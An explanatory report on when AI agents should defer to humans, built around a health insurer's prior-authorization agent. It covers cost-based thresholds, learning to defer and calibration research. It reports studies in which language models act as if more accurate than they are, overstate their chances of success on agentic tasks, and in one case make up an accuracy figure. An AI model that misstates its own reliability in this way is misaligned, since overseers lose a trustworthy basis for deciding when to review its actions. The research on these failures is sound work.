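# Which AI agent decisions should be reserved for humans regardless of model confidence

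## Two ways to decide when a person must decide

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as sending a message, paying a bill, deleting a file or approving an application. Whoever deploys an agent has to settle which decisions it may make alone and which it must hand to a person. One kind of rule is deferral, where the agent hands over a particular case because it is likely to get that case wrong or because a person is likely to do better. The other is reservation, where certain kinds of decisions belong to a person however confident the system is. Machine learning researchers have worked out deferral in detail. Reservation is much older and comes from law, which has long limited what the holder of a duty or power may pass to someone else.

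In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher James Moor (1979) asked whether some decisions should be reserved for humans. At the time, MYCIN, the medical program he discusses, could only recommend drugs to physicians. The question has become practical now that agents can act on their own conclusions. A hospital, bank or insurer answers it, deliberately or not, whenever it sets an agent's permissions.

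### What counts as an agent's decision

Researchers do not agree on what "agent" means. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's, in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. The disagreement matters little here because both definitions describe systems that act. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) contrasts a plain language model, which can describe investment strategies, with an agent, which can place the trades.

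An agent runs in a loop in which it gathers context, takes an action, and observes the outcome, according to the glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). The actions it can take depend on its tools, which are the functions and accounts its operator has opened to it. Whether it can act without asking depends on how the operator has configured it. For example, two agents may have the same access to a payment system, but one pays at once while the other stops for approval.

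"Making a decision" is ambiguous too. Moor's narrow sense covers only selecting a course of action, as when someone picks a card in a card trick. The broad sense also includes finding out what the options are and weighing them to reach a choice. An agent can do nearly all of this work and leave a person only the final selection, which raises problems later in this report.

For practical purposes, an agent has decided something when its choice takes effect without further human action. This happens more often than it might seem. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) points out that every action an agent takes includes an implicit choice to proceed without asking for guidance, even if nobody designed that choice into the system.

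### The insurer's agent

A health insurer might use an agent for prior authorization, in which the insurer decides whether to pay for care before the patient receives it. A physician requests a scan of a patient's spine and sends the records. The agent compares the request with the insurer's coverage rules and can then approve it, deny it, or refer it to a doctor who works for the insurer.

The example is only slightly idealized. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of US state insurance regulators, in which 37% of large health insurers reported using AI for prior authorization. *Humana, Ochsner partner on AI prior authorization pilot* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the insurer Humana and Ochsner, a Louisiana hospital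 system, were running a pilot that largely automates the request process.

### The threshold rule

The insurer could have its agent refer a request to the doctor whenever the agent's confidence falls below a threshold. Confidence is the probability that a system assigns to its own answer being right. With a threshold of 90%, the agent approves the spinal scan if it reaches "approve" with 97% confidence, and refers the request if it reaches "approve" with 70%. The right threshold depends on how bad a wrong action would be compared with using an hour of the doctor's time.

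A confidence threshold works only if the agent is calibrated, meaning that 90% of the answers it gives at 90% confidence are right. If only 75% of those answers are right, the insurer expects at most one error in ten near its 90% threshold but gets one in four. Calibration is different from accuracy, which is the share of all answers that are right. An agent that reports 60% confidence on every spinal scan request and is right on 60% of them is perfectly calibrated, but it still gets 40% of them wrong.

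"Right" also needs a standard. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's model, the correct answer is whatever the human who delegated the task would have chosen. A similar standard fits the insurer, where the agent's answer is right if careful doctors with the same records and coverage rules would reach it too. So even a threshold rule contains a human judgment, which people made in advance when they chose the standard for the agent's answers.

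### The reservation rule

A reservation rule applies regardless of the agent's confidence. Under the insurer's rule, every denial goes to a doctor, even one the agent reached with 99.9% confidence. The agent may issue approvals alone.

Writers on government and on AI companies have proposed rules of this form. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) holds that some governing decisions, including those that determine fundamental rights or have irreversible consequences, "cannot be legitimately delegated to algorithmic systems, regardless of technical capability". In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) would like AI developers to disclose which decisions they commit to leaving to humans however capable their agents become. Candidates include decisions about large training runs and shutting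 down agents. A written set of such decisions is a reservation list, and the insurer's list has a single entry.

The two rules rest on different ideas of what qualifies someone to decide. Moor distinguishes the ability to make a decision from the power to make it. Many people may have the ability to make a US president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power, which comes from an election. A threshold rule is about ability, specifically how likely this agent is to get this case right, while a reservation rule is about power, which an agent doesn't gain by becoming more able.

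Side by side, with the threshold at 90%, the rules handle the insurer's requests like this:

| The agent's answer | Threshold rule | Reservation rule |
|---|---|---|
| Approve, 97% confident | Agent approves | Agent approves |
| Approve, 70% confident | Doctor | Agent approves |
| Deny, 70% confident | Doctor | Doctor |
| Deny, 99.9% confident | Agent denies | Doctor |

On its own, the reservation rule lets the agent approve a request even if it is only moderately confident that it has understood the request. An insurer that wants to limit mistaken payments would therefore use both rules, which are compatible. A threshold requires a reliable confidence score for every case, while a reservation requires no score, but someone must define what counts as a denial.

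The dispute is over denials the AI is confident about, and US insurers have publicly supported reserving these for humans. In June 2026 they presented state regulators with slides, NAIC's *Prior Authorization Industry Initiative* (2026), that include the heading "AI Limited to Approvals" and commit the companies to having a licensed clinician review every denial based on medical necessity. The insurers say in the slides that they already do this. Four states also passed bills in 2025 to stop insurers from using AI to deny prior authorization requests, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026).

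### Making, approving and answering for a decision

The insurers' commitment is to review, which is vaguer than it sounds. A doctor can stand in at least three relations to a denial.

The doctor may make the decision by reading the patient's records, judging whether the scan is necessary, and choosing, which is deciding in the broad sense. The doctor may instead approve a denial that the agent has already drafted, with a summary of the file and a reason, by signing it or sending it back. Or somebody may answer for the decision by explaining it to the patient, defending it on appeal, or paying if it proves wrongful. The insurer's medical director may answer for thousands of denials in this way without having seen any of them.

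People who use agents seem to distinguish between how much of the work an AI should do and where authority over consequential decisions should remain. Participants in the study *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) judged the two separately. Standard descriptions of agents make this distinction less carefully. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed systems, draws on a scale that grades autonomy by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. The scale measures how much a person takes part but not who answers for the result, and an observer might be fully answerable while an operator is not.

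Approval is the role most easily mistaken for another. A doctor's signature on a denial looks the same whether the doctor thought about the case or clicked through it. Approval without independent judgment is ratification, and Pistillo and colleagues warn, in their own setting, that formal authorization by a human may not guarantee a human decision. In insurance, this can happen without bad faith on the doctor's part. Many health plans are already legally required to have a medical professional review every denial. But Mello and colleagues worry that when an AI tool has assembled the evidence and written the summary, the reviewer starts with a notion of the right answer. They also report concern that insurers press reviewers to follow the AI's recommendation. In effect, they want the doctor to make the decision and not only approve it. They would have insurers attest that in complex cases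 the professional works without an AI-written summary and a recommendation to deny.

The insurer's reservation rule should require the doctor to make any decision to deny. A rule that requires only the doctor's signature is weaker, and some of the arguments for reservation do not support it.

Responsibility for a decision, by contrast, stays with people whichever rule the insurer adopts. A computer may cause a decision, but it is not legally or morally responsible for it. As Moor observes, "One cannot sue a computer." If the agent denies the scan on its own at 99.9% confidence, the insurer still has to answer to the patient. So the need for a human to be answerable does not by itself show that a human must decide. Employers answer for many decisions that their staff make without consulting them, and anyone who argues from responsibility that decisions should be reserved for humans has to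 explain why an agent's decisions should be different.

### The question

The reservation rule is easy to defend as long as the agent makes many mistakes. A wrong denial can leave a patient without treatment, and a doctor who reads the file may catch the mistake.

The defense weakens as the agent improves. If a well-calibrated agent issues 100,000 denials at 99.9% confidence, about 100 of them are wrong. A doctor who reads all 100,000 might find every one of those errors, but if the doctor also overturns one in a thousand of the sound denials, that adds about 100 new errors. The errors are unequal, since a wrongful approval costs money and a wrongful denial may harm someone's health. This is a good reason to set a higher confidence threshold for denials than for approvals, but it is not obviously a reason to remove the threshold from the rule.

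We assume an accurate agent for the sake of argument, and research in other fields suggests this is not far-fetched. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) cites research in which algorithms may improve on biased or inattentive judges in bail decisions, and in which AI systems make better diagnoses than many doctors. For prior authorization, Mello and colleagues find little evidence on how well the tools work, and note that many insurers do not document the accuracy of the models they use. The existing process is not a gold standard either. They cite a figure that nearly 82% of appealed denials were overturned in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of the US public insurance program for older people. Few patients appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases than most, so the error rate across all denials is probably lower, by an unknown amount.

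The assumption has a limit because not every decision has a clear standard for judging it. Moor separates decisions under clear standards, such as which horse to bet on, where the race settles who was right, from decisions under fuzzy ones, such as which career to pursue. Medical necessity lies somewhere between. "Accurate" has a plain meaning for requests on which careful doctors would agree, but there may be no correct answer to requests that would divide them. A high score on the first group is no evidence about the second.

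For requests on which careful doctors would agree, suppose the insurer knows that its agent's denials are right 99.9% of the time, that the agent's confidence figures are calibrated, and that the insurer's doctors are no more accurate. What could still justify a rule that sends every denial to a doctor?

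## How confidence-based deferral works

Under the theory of deferral, the harm done by a wrongful denial is not enough on its own to reserve the decision for a doctor. Harm is one of the quantities that set the threshold, which is the confidence a model needs to decide without the doctor. Greater harm raises the threshold, but only up to a limit that depends on how often the doctor is wrong.

### The price of a referral

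Suppose a doctor's review costs $20 and a wrongful denial costs $2,000, including the harm to the patient. (Both figures are only illustrative.) Call the review cost c_l, for labor, and the cost of a wrong action c_w. Let p be the probability that the agent's denial is right. If the agent issues the denial, the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_w. If it refers the request to a doctor who never errs, the cost is c_l. Referral is cheaper when c_l is less than (1 − p) × c_w, which rearranges to:

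p < 1 − c_l / c_w

With these numbers the threshold is 1 − 20/2,000, or 0.99, where both options cost $20 on average. Issuing the denial costs an average of $2 at a confidence of 0.999 and $100 at 0.95.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that for a calibrated agent this threshold is the only one that minimizes expected cost. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, and researchers choose very different ratios. In one test by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, a wrong action costs four times as much as a referral, so the threshold is 0.75. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on content moderation, sets the cost of human review at about 0.64 of the cost of an undetected error, so a system should keep any case it has more than a 36% chance of getting right. The ratio also depends on whose losses count. If the insurer counted only its own expected loss from a wrongful denial, which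 might be $100 because few patients appeal, its threshold would fall to 0.80.

Some mistakes can cost more than others. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the general rule, which is to find the answer with the lowest expected loss and refer the case if that loss exceeds the cost of referral. If a wrongful approval costs the insurer $500, the agent needs a confidence of 0.96 to approve and 0.99 to deny.

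All of this assumes that the agent is calibrated. If it reports 0.995 for a denial that has a 0.97 probability of being right, the report clears the threshold and the agent issues the denial at an expected cost of $60, when referral would have cost $20. An agent that reports 0.98 when the true probability is 0.998 makes a cheaper mistake, spending $20 on a referral to avoid an expected loss of $4. Excess caution can waste at most $20 on a case, while overconfidence can waste almost $2,000.

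DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also prove that a constant bias in either direction raises expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) studies a small language model that can hand its work to a larger one, and concludes that better calibration helps more than a cleverer rule for routing cases. How well language models are calibrated in practice is a separate, empirical question.

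### When the doctor can be wrong too

Real doctors make mistakes. Suppose the doctor is wrong in a fraction e of cases, and a mistake costs the same whoever makes it. A referral now costs c_l + e × c_w, and the agent should refer the request when:

p < 1 − c_l / c_w − e

If the doctor errs in 2% of cases, the threshold drops from 0.99 to 0.97. In that case, the overconfident agent in the example above did no damage. Its denial was right with probability 0.97 and cost $60 on average. A referral would also have cost $60 on average, $20 for the doctor's time and $40 for the doctor's expected mistakes.

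Shaikh derives the same threshold for a reviewer that is itself an AI model. In that case, the threshold is the reviewer's probability of being right minus the ratio of the penalty for handing over to the penalty for a wrong answer. Shaikh's model can also hand over partway through a task. Early on, the remaining work is a reason to hand over at once, but the next few steps may show whether the model will succeed, which is a reason to wait.

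The table shows what happens to the threshold as the stakes rise and a review still costs $20.

| Cost of a wrong decision | Threshold if the doctor never errs | Threshold if the doctor errs in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| $2,000 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| $20,000 | 0.999 | 0.979 |
| $2,000,000 | 0.99999 | 0.97999 |

As c_w grows without limit, the threshold approaches 1 − e, which is 0.98 here, rather than 1. Higher stakes make both the agent's and the doctor's mistakes more expensive. Eventually the cost of the doctor's time is negligible by comparison, and the choice depends only on who is more likely to be right. If an agent is right 99.9% of the time and a mistake costs $2,000, its denial has an expected cost of $2, against $60 for a referral. If a mistake costs $2 million, the figures are $2,000 and $40,020, so the expected saving from letting the agent decide rises from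 $58 to $38,020.

High stakes alone therefore never justify reserving a decision for a person if the system is known to err less often and mistakes by either would be equally harmful.

This result holds only if there is a standard by which the person can be wrong. If the standard is the person's own choice, as in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's model, e is zero by definition and the threshold does approach 1. That standard suits decisions that express someone's own wishes, such as whether to undergo spinal surgery, but not judgments of medical necessity, which a doctor can get wrong.

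### Three ways out

Someone who still wants to reserve the decision for a human can deny that the agent's accuracy is known, argue that machine errors are worse or more correlated than human ones, or give a reason unrelated to error.

Knowing that a system is very accurate takes a lot of evidence. If an agent makes no mistakes on m test cases, the highest error rate b consistent with that record, at 95% confidence, solves (1 − b)^m = 0.05. Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 test cases with no mistakes. An insurer could collect that many for common scans, but nobody can for a decision that comes up once in ten years, and some of the highest-stakes decisions are that rare. The human error rate on such decisions is usually unknown too, so the lack of evidence is a reason to prefer a human only if there is some other ground for trusting the human more.

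The agent's errors might also do more harm than the doctor's. If a wrongful denial by the agent cost $6,000, perhaps because it is harder to notice and reverse, and one by the doctor still cost $2,000, the threshold would go back up from 0.97 to 0.99. It would never pass about 0.993, however large the two costs became, if the agent's stayed three times the doctor's. Correlated errors are harder to fit into the formula, which adds up errors one at a time and so counts 100 identical mistakes the same as 100 scattered ones. An agent that misreads one coverage rule may wrongly deny every patient with the same rare disease, while doctors' mistakes are likely to be more scattered. If harm grows faster than the number of errors, the threshold should be higher than the formula gives.

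Both of these reasons concern error, so they weaken as the agent becomes more reliable. A reason about who should decide holds even if the agent is always right. Suppose it wrongs patients to have a machine deny them care, even correctly, and that this wrong counts as a cost k on every denial the agent issues. Once k exceeds c_l + e × c_w, which is $60 in the example, the agent should refer every denial, including those it is certain about, which amounts to reserving denials for humans. Many people who hold such reasons would refuse to put a price on them and would treat the reservation as a limit on the calculation. Either way, the theory of deferral provides no way to determine whether such a wrong exists or how serious it is.

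### Fixing an error rate instead of a price

It is often hard to quantify how bad an error or a deferral is, even when only errors matter. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) give the example of an autopilot that can hand control back to the driver, and doubt that anyone could sensibly quantify the harm from its mistakes and handovers. They instead use selective prediction, in which a system may decline to answer and its designer chooses the acceptable error rate for the answers it gives.

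The idea goes back to early work on pattern recognition. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rule for rejecting cases and how the error rate relates to the rejection rate. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the modern form, in which a system rejects a case when its most probable answer has a probability of at most 1 − c, where c is the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. The insurer's threshold of 0.99 corresponds to a c of 0.01.

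*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each type of answer. An insurer whose agent was overconfident only about denials could raise the denial threshold and leave the approval threshold unchanged.

Any threshold trades coverage, the share of cases the system keeps, against selective risk, its error rate on those cases. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose the threshold. The insurer can set the highest error rate it will accept and have the agent keep as many requests as possible within that limit. Or it can set the share of requests the agent must keep, perhaps because it has a limited number of doctors to review the rest, and minimize the agent's error rate on the requests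 it keeps.

Geifman and El-Yaniv take the first approach. Their algorithm ranks test cases by the system's confidence and searches for a threshold that keeps as many as possible. At each candidate threshold, it calculates an upper bound on the true error rate, to allow for luck in the test cases, and compares that bound with the target error rate. They tested it on a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories and gets about 6.5% of them wrong. With a 1% target, the network kept 78.6% of new images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a 2% target, it kept 84.7% and got 1.49% of those wrong.

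This method doesn't require calibrated confidence. More confident answers only need to be right more often, because the test cases show the error rate at each threshold. But the target is an average, so the error rate can be much higher for some of the answers the model keeps. The figures above imply that the network was wrong on about 9% of the extra images it kept when the target rose from 1% to 2%. A rule that weighs the consequences of a mistake in each case would refer those images if the consequences were serious enough. An insurer that promises an overall error rate of 2% may therefore be making some denials that are much less reliable.

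### Learning where the doctor is better

Doctors are better at some cases than at others, so the single error rate used so far is a simplification. A good rule would send them the cases where they help. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, named this problem learning to defer. They imagine a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is poor at recognizing the non-pigmented kind. A confidence threshold would pass those cases to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, it may be better for the model to answer despite its uncertainty.

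Their solution is to train the model on the mistakes of the whole system, including the doctor's. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the loss for a single case as:

(1 − r) × model error + r × expert error

Here r is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it doesn't, and each error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. They prove that the average loss is lowest when the model gives its most probable answer and defers whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) adds a cost for each deferral. The system should then defer only if the expert's chance of being right exceeds the model's by more than that cost. If the cost is c_l / c_w, this is the insurer's formula with a different value of e for each request.

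Training a model directly on this loss is hard. Training changes a model's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss. A count of errors gives no direction, because it stays the same until some answer changes and then jumps. Researchers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute for the count. The surrogate should be consistent, meaning that a model that minimizes it, given enough data and flexibility, makes the same decisions as one that minimizes the count.

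Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more possible answer. On each training case, the loss falls as the model gives more weight to the right answer and, if the expert got that case right, to "defer". Suppose that for one kind of request, approval is right 70% of the time, denial is right 30% of the time, and the doctor is right 90% of the time. The weights for "approve", "deny" and "defer" settle in the proportion 70 to 30 to 90, or about 0.37, 0.16 and 0.47, so the model defers. Consistency guarantees little for a model too simple to represent the best rule. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) addresses this with surrogates that also lead to an error-free rule whenever the model can represent one.

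Training the model alone, estimating the expert's accuracy separately, and comparing the two is easier than training the model and the deferral rule together. But Mozannar and Sontag show that the separate method can fail when the model has limited capacity, because training uses some of that capacity on cases the expert already handles well. In 200 simulated problems of this kind, joint training was 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average. On a task of finding offensive tweets, with a more capable model and one of the simulated experts, the two methods were nearly equal, at 92.9% and 92.4%. Joint training is therefore probably less important for a highly capable agent.

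In the tweet experiment, the model on its own wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English at a rate 23 percentage points higher than other harmless tweets. The simulated expert's gap was only 3 points, but when the separately trained system deferred some tweets to this expert, the overall gap rose to 45 points. A system with a fair reviewer can still be unfair, because the result also depends on which cases the reviewer gets.

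An insurer's main obstacle is likely to be data. To learn where its doctors are wrong, it needs past requests for which someone other than the reviewing doctor has established the right answer.

### When low confidence is a poor reason to refer

A simple confidence threshold ignores which cases the expert handles well, but it often works well anyway. Jitkrittum and colleagues study chains of models in which a second model takes the expert's role. They find that for the threshold to be enough, ranking cases by the first model's confidence has to give the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the second model. This is true, for instance, if the second model is equally accurate on every case.

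A single confidence threshold can fail when the human reviewer is a specialist, whose accuracy varies by type of case. Suppose the insurer's doctor is an orthopedist who is right on 99% of spinal scans but only 80% of genetic tests, while the agent is right on 95% and 90%. A threshold of 0.97 sends both kinds of request to the doctor. The scans should be sent, because the doctor is more accurate by 4 percentage points and a review costs the equivalent of 1. But sending the genetic tests doubles their error rate, from 10% to 20%.

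Low confidence can also mean that nobody is likely to do better. When careful doctors disagree about a request, the agent should be unsure what a reviewer will say, but one more doctor's opinion may be no closer to the standard that the insurer uses, in which case the insurer pays $20 without gaining accuracy. It might still want a person to settle such requests, but it would need a reason other than accuracy.

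Confidence is least useful when the world has changed since the agent learned from it. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, asks when raising a threshold makes the remaining answers more accurate. The condition is that the answers in any band of confidence are no more accurate than the answers above that band. Doku found that this held in a simulation of prior authorization, in which a statistical model assigned 10,000 hospital stays to one of 12 care pathways:

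| Confidence threshold | Share of cases the model keeps | Accuracy on those cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 34.8% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 64.3% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 86.4% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 93.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 98.6% |

The model's confidence scores rank cases well, but the model is weak, so an insurer that wanted 97% accuracy could automate less than 3% of the cases. A stronger system would automate far more. Assigning a case to a pathway is also different from deciding on coverage.

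The condition failed in a test on film ratings. Doku measured confidence by how much past data the model had. For users the model had never seen, dropping the least-supported quarter of its predictions reduced the typical error from 1.057 to 1.012 rating points. But when Doku trained the model on early ratings and tested it on later ones, dropping the least-supported quarter raised the error from 1.027 to 1.035. Having many old ratings doesn't help the model if tastes have changed. Adjusting the thresholds to recent data didn't fix the problem, but measuring confidence by the agreement among five separately trained models mostly did. Doku acknowledges that the evidence for this failure comes mainly from one dataset, but the same failure could easily arise in insurance. If the coverage rule for spinal scans changed in January, an agent that had handled thousands of requests under the old rule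 might be most confident about the requests it now gets wrong.

### When both know something

Deferral gives each case to either the agent or a human expert, which wastes information if each knows something the other doesn't. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four possible answers, where two yes-or-no facts determine which is right. The agent knows one fact and the expert knows the other. Each can rule out two answers and must guess between the other two, so each is right half the time. No rule for choosing which of them decides does better, although someone who knew both facts would always be right.

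One proposed alternative to deferral is for the model to ask the expert for information and then decide. Researchers tested this on about 4,400 chest X-rays, with experts simulated from physicians' annotations. When the expert supplied only a verdict of healthy or not, the method did no better than deferral. When the model learned what share of the physicians saw each of four conditions, accuracy was up to about 5% higher than with deferral. But the system outperformed both the expert alone and the machine alone only when it asked about at least 95% of the images, which saves very little human work.

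Private information also makes it harder to choose who should decide. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, note that a deferral rule must choose between the human and the model without knowing what only the human knows. A doctor may know something decisive about one request from having treated the patient, and nothing useful about another that looks identical on file. The rule can use only the doctor's average accuracy on such files, so it will sometimes choose wrongly. A rule that could predict exactly when the doctor would be right would contain so much of the doctor's knowledge that the insurer might not need the doctor.

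If a doctor knows something the agent doesn't, that is a reason to consult the doctor, but not necessarily to let the doctor decide, since the agent could ask for the information and use it.

A better argument from error for sending every denial to a doctor is that two independent checks catch more mistakes than one. This holds even if the doctor is less accurate than the agent, provided that a wrongful denial costs far more than a wrongful approval. Suppose the agent's denials are right 99.9% of the time, the doctor independently errs in 2% of cases, and a wrongful approval costs $500. Reviewing a denial costs about $30, made up of $20 for the doctor's time and about $10 for the chance that the doctor overturns a sound denial. The review removes nearly all of the expected loss from a wrongful denial. If a wrongful denial costs $2,000, that expected loss is only $2, so the review costs more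 than it saves. If a wrongful denial costs $100,000, the expected loss is $100, and the review saves about three times what it costs.

The earlier result about high stakes doesn't apply here because the doctor's most common mistake, approving a scan that the rules exclude, now does little harm. So when stakes are large and one kind of error does much more harm than the other, a second check on every denial can be justified. The check has to be independent, which it may not be if the doctor starts from the agent's draft. A second AI system whose errors were independent of the first's would do the job as well as a doctor, probably for less than $20.

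## How well systems know when to defer

A threshold rule requires confidence scores that are close to the model's actual accuracy, at least near the threshold. Researchers have tested this by observing when language models choose to hand over a case, and by asking models how confident they are, as a number, and comparing that with their results. Both kinds of test find overconfidence more often than underconfidence, and the gap between confidence and accuracy is often large.

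### Applying the rule without knowing the odds

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, who proved the threshold result for calibrated agents, also tested eight language models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families. They used four datasets of human decisions: whether hotel guests kept their bookings, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers judged a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred. Each model predicted the human decision, then either acted on its prediction or escalated to a person. Each case came with a hint about how predictable it was, for instance that the lender approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers varied the accuracy in the hint to estimate the point at which each model escalates half its cases, which they call its implicit threshold.

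The implicit thresholds ran from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for two models, which would escalate more than half of their cases even if the hint gave an accuracy of 100%. The thresholds did not consistently rise or fall with model size. GPT-5-nano, which is smaller than GPT-5-mini, had a higher threshold of 91%, while the smaller of the two Qwen models had a lower threshold than the larger one. The prompts stated no costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But an insurer that replaced one model with another could unintentionally change how many requests reach its doctors.

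The researchers then removed the hint and inferred each model's implied accuracy from its escalation rate. In 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case, the model acted as if it were more accurate than it was. Averages can hide these errors: GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy was 80% and its actual accuracy 78%, but its implied accuracy was 38 percentage points too low on one type of loan application and 27 points too high on one type of comment.

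Telling a model how much worse a wrong action is than an escalation helped most when the model also reasoned before choosing. If a wrong action is four times as bad, the model should act only when it is more than 75% confident that the action is right. With that ratio, the smaller Qwen model made the better choice in 62.0% of cases at first, 63.9% when told the ratio, and 78.8% when told the ratio and allowed to reason. GPT-5-mini went from 64.7% to 87.1% with both changes.

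Fine-tuning the smaller Qwen model was more effective still. The researchers trained it on worked examples showing how to take the accuracy from the hint, calculate the expected cost of acting, and compare it with the cost of escalating. The model then chose correctly in 98% to 100% of cases, even on film preferences, which were not in its training data. Without the hint, the figure fell to about 84%.

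Even the 84% figure overstates the model's ability to judge when to defer. The tests covered six cost ratios from 2 to 50, which correspond to accuracy thresholds from 50% to 98%. When the model wasn't given its accuracy, it made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and applied the rule to it correctly. A model that assumes 80% acts at a cost ratio of 2 and escalates at 8 or more, and those are usually the right choices whatever its real accuracy is. At a ratio of 4, where real accuracy matters most, the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. It had learned to apply the rule without learning how accurate it was. An insurer could measure that accuracy by recording how often the agent has been right on each type of request, though this is more work than asking the agent how sure it is.

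Models came closer to treating decisions as reserved for humans on a fifth dataset, made up of dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups of people. The six models tested on it escalated 68% to 98% of the dilemmas with the hint, and about as many without it. The smaller Qwen model usually acts once its accuracy passes about 56%, but here it escalated 68% of cases even though its accuracy was 61%. It seems to have responded to the kind of decision as well as to its odds of being right, although nobody had given it a list of reserved decisions. An operator who changes models can't count on the new one behaving the same way.

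### What stated confidence is worth

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to state their confidence on six sets of questions. On average, the models reported 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The gap depended on difficulty. Most models were underconfident on easy science and reading questions. On the hardest version of a task about predicting a person's age at death, they reported 34% confidence when the true probability was about 10%. People show the same pattern, and one explanation is that confidence responds too weakly to difficulty.

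Some newer models do better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions by the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer at 0.105. Someone who guessed among the four options and always reported 25% would score 0.1875 on average, and five of the models did worse. The human baseline is weak because it comes from one volunteer, but scores varied widely between models. Results also depend on the task. *BAS* (2026), which evaluated twelve models, found almost no calibration error among large models on multiple-choice medical questions but severe overconfidence on harder tasks.

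The medical result may be less reassuring than it seems for an insurer whose requests are mostly routine. A deferral rule exists to find the few hard requests, and confidence is most inflated on hard questions.

Agents also have to predict whether a long series of steps will succeed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models attempted 100 difficult software tasks, then a second copy of each model reviewed the finished work and estimated the chance that it was correct. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra listed open geometry problems that it gave itself at least an even chance of solving, then attempted them. It solved nine of the 87 that were well posed and still open.

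| Study | Model | Average stated chance of success | Actual success rate | Chance that a success outranks a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% |
| Khaitan and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% | 71% |

Both studies used very hard tasks, where overconfidence should be worst. In the geometry study, the selection method probably widened the gap too, because a model that keeps only the problems it rates highly tends to keep the ones it has overrated.

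The last column of the table matters more for deferral. It gives the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so 50% is no better than a coin toss. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures this ability to tell successes from failures separately from calibration, and the coding results show why. Kaddour and colleagues almost eliminated GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error by rescaling its estimates to match its results. But rescaling doesn't change the order of the estimates, so a failure would still outrank a success 42% of the time. Most tasks would get an estimate near 35%, and a threshold well above that would refer nearly all of them to a human. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's estimates were further from the truth but more useful for choosing which problems to refer. It solved 24% of the problems it rated at 75% or higher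 and 7% of the rest.

Changing the prompt can reduce overconfidence. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing model to look for bugs before giving an estimate, it gave at least a 70% chance of success to 45% of failed tasks, down from 72%. Tracking the agent's confidence during the task was less useful. Claude's confidence fell during 97% of tasks, and the average drop was slightly larger for successful tasks than for failed ones.

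Training can also improve an agent's forecasts, though so far this has been shown in small models. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent for estimates that matched its eventual results in text-based simulated environments. The agent got better at identifying which tasks it would fail, but there was much weaker evidence that it could tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Similarly, the insurer's agent might know that genetic tests are difficult but be unable to tell when it has misread a particular patient's file.

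### Close to certainty

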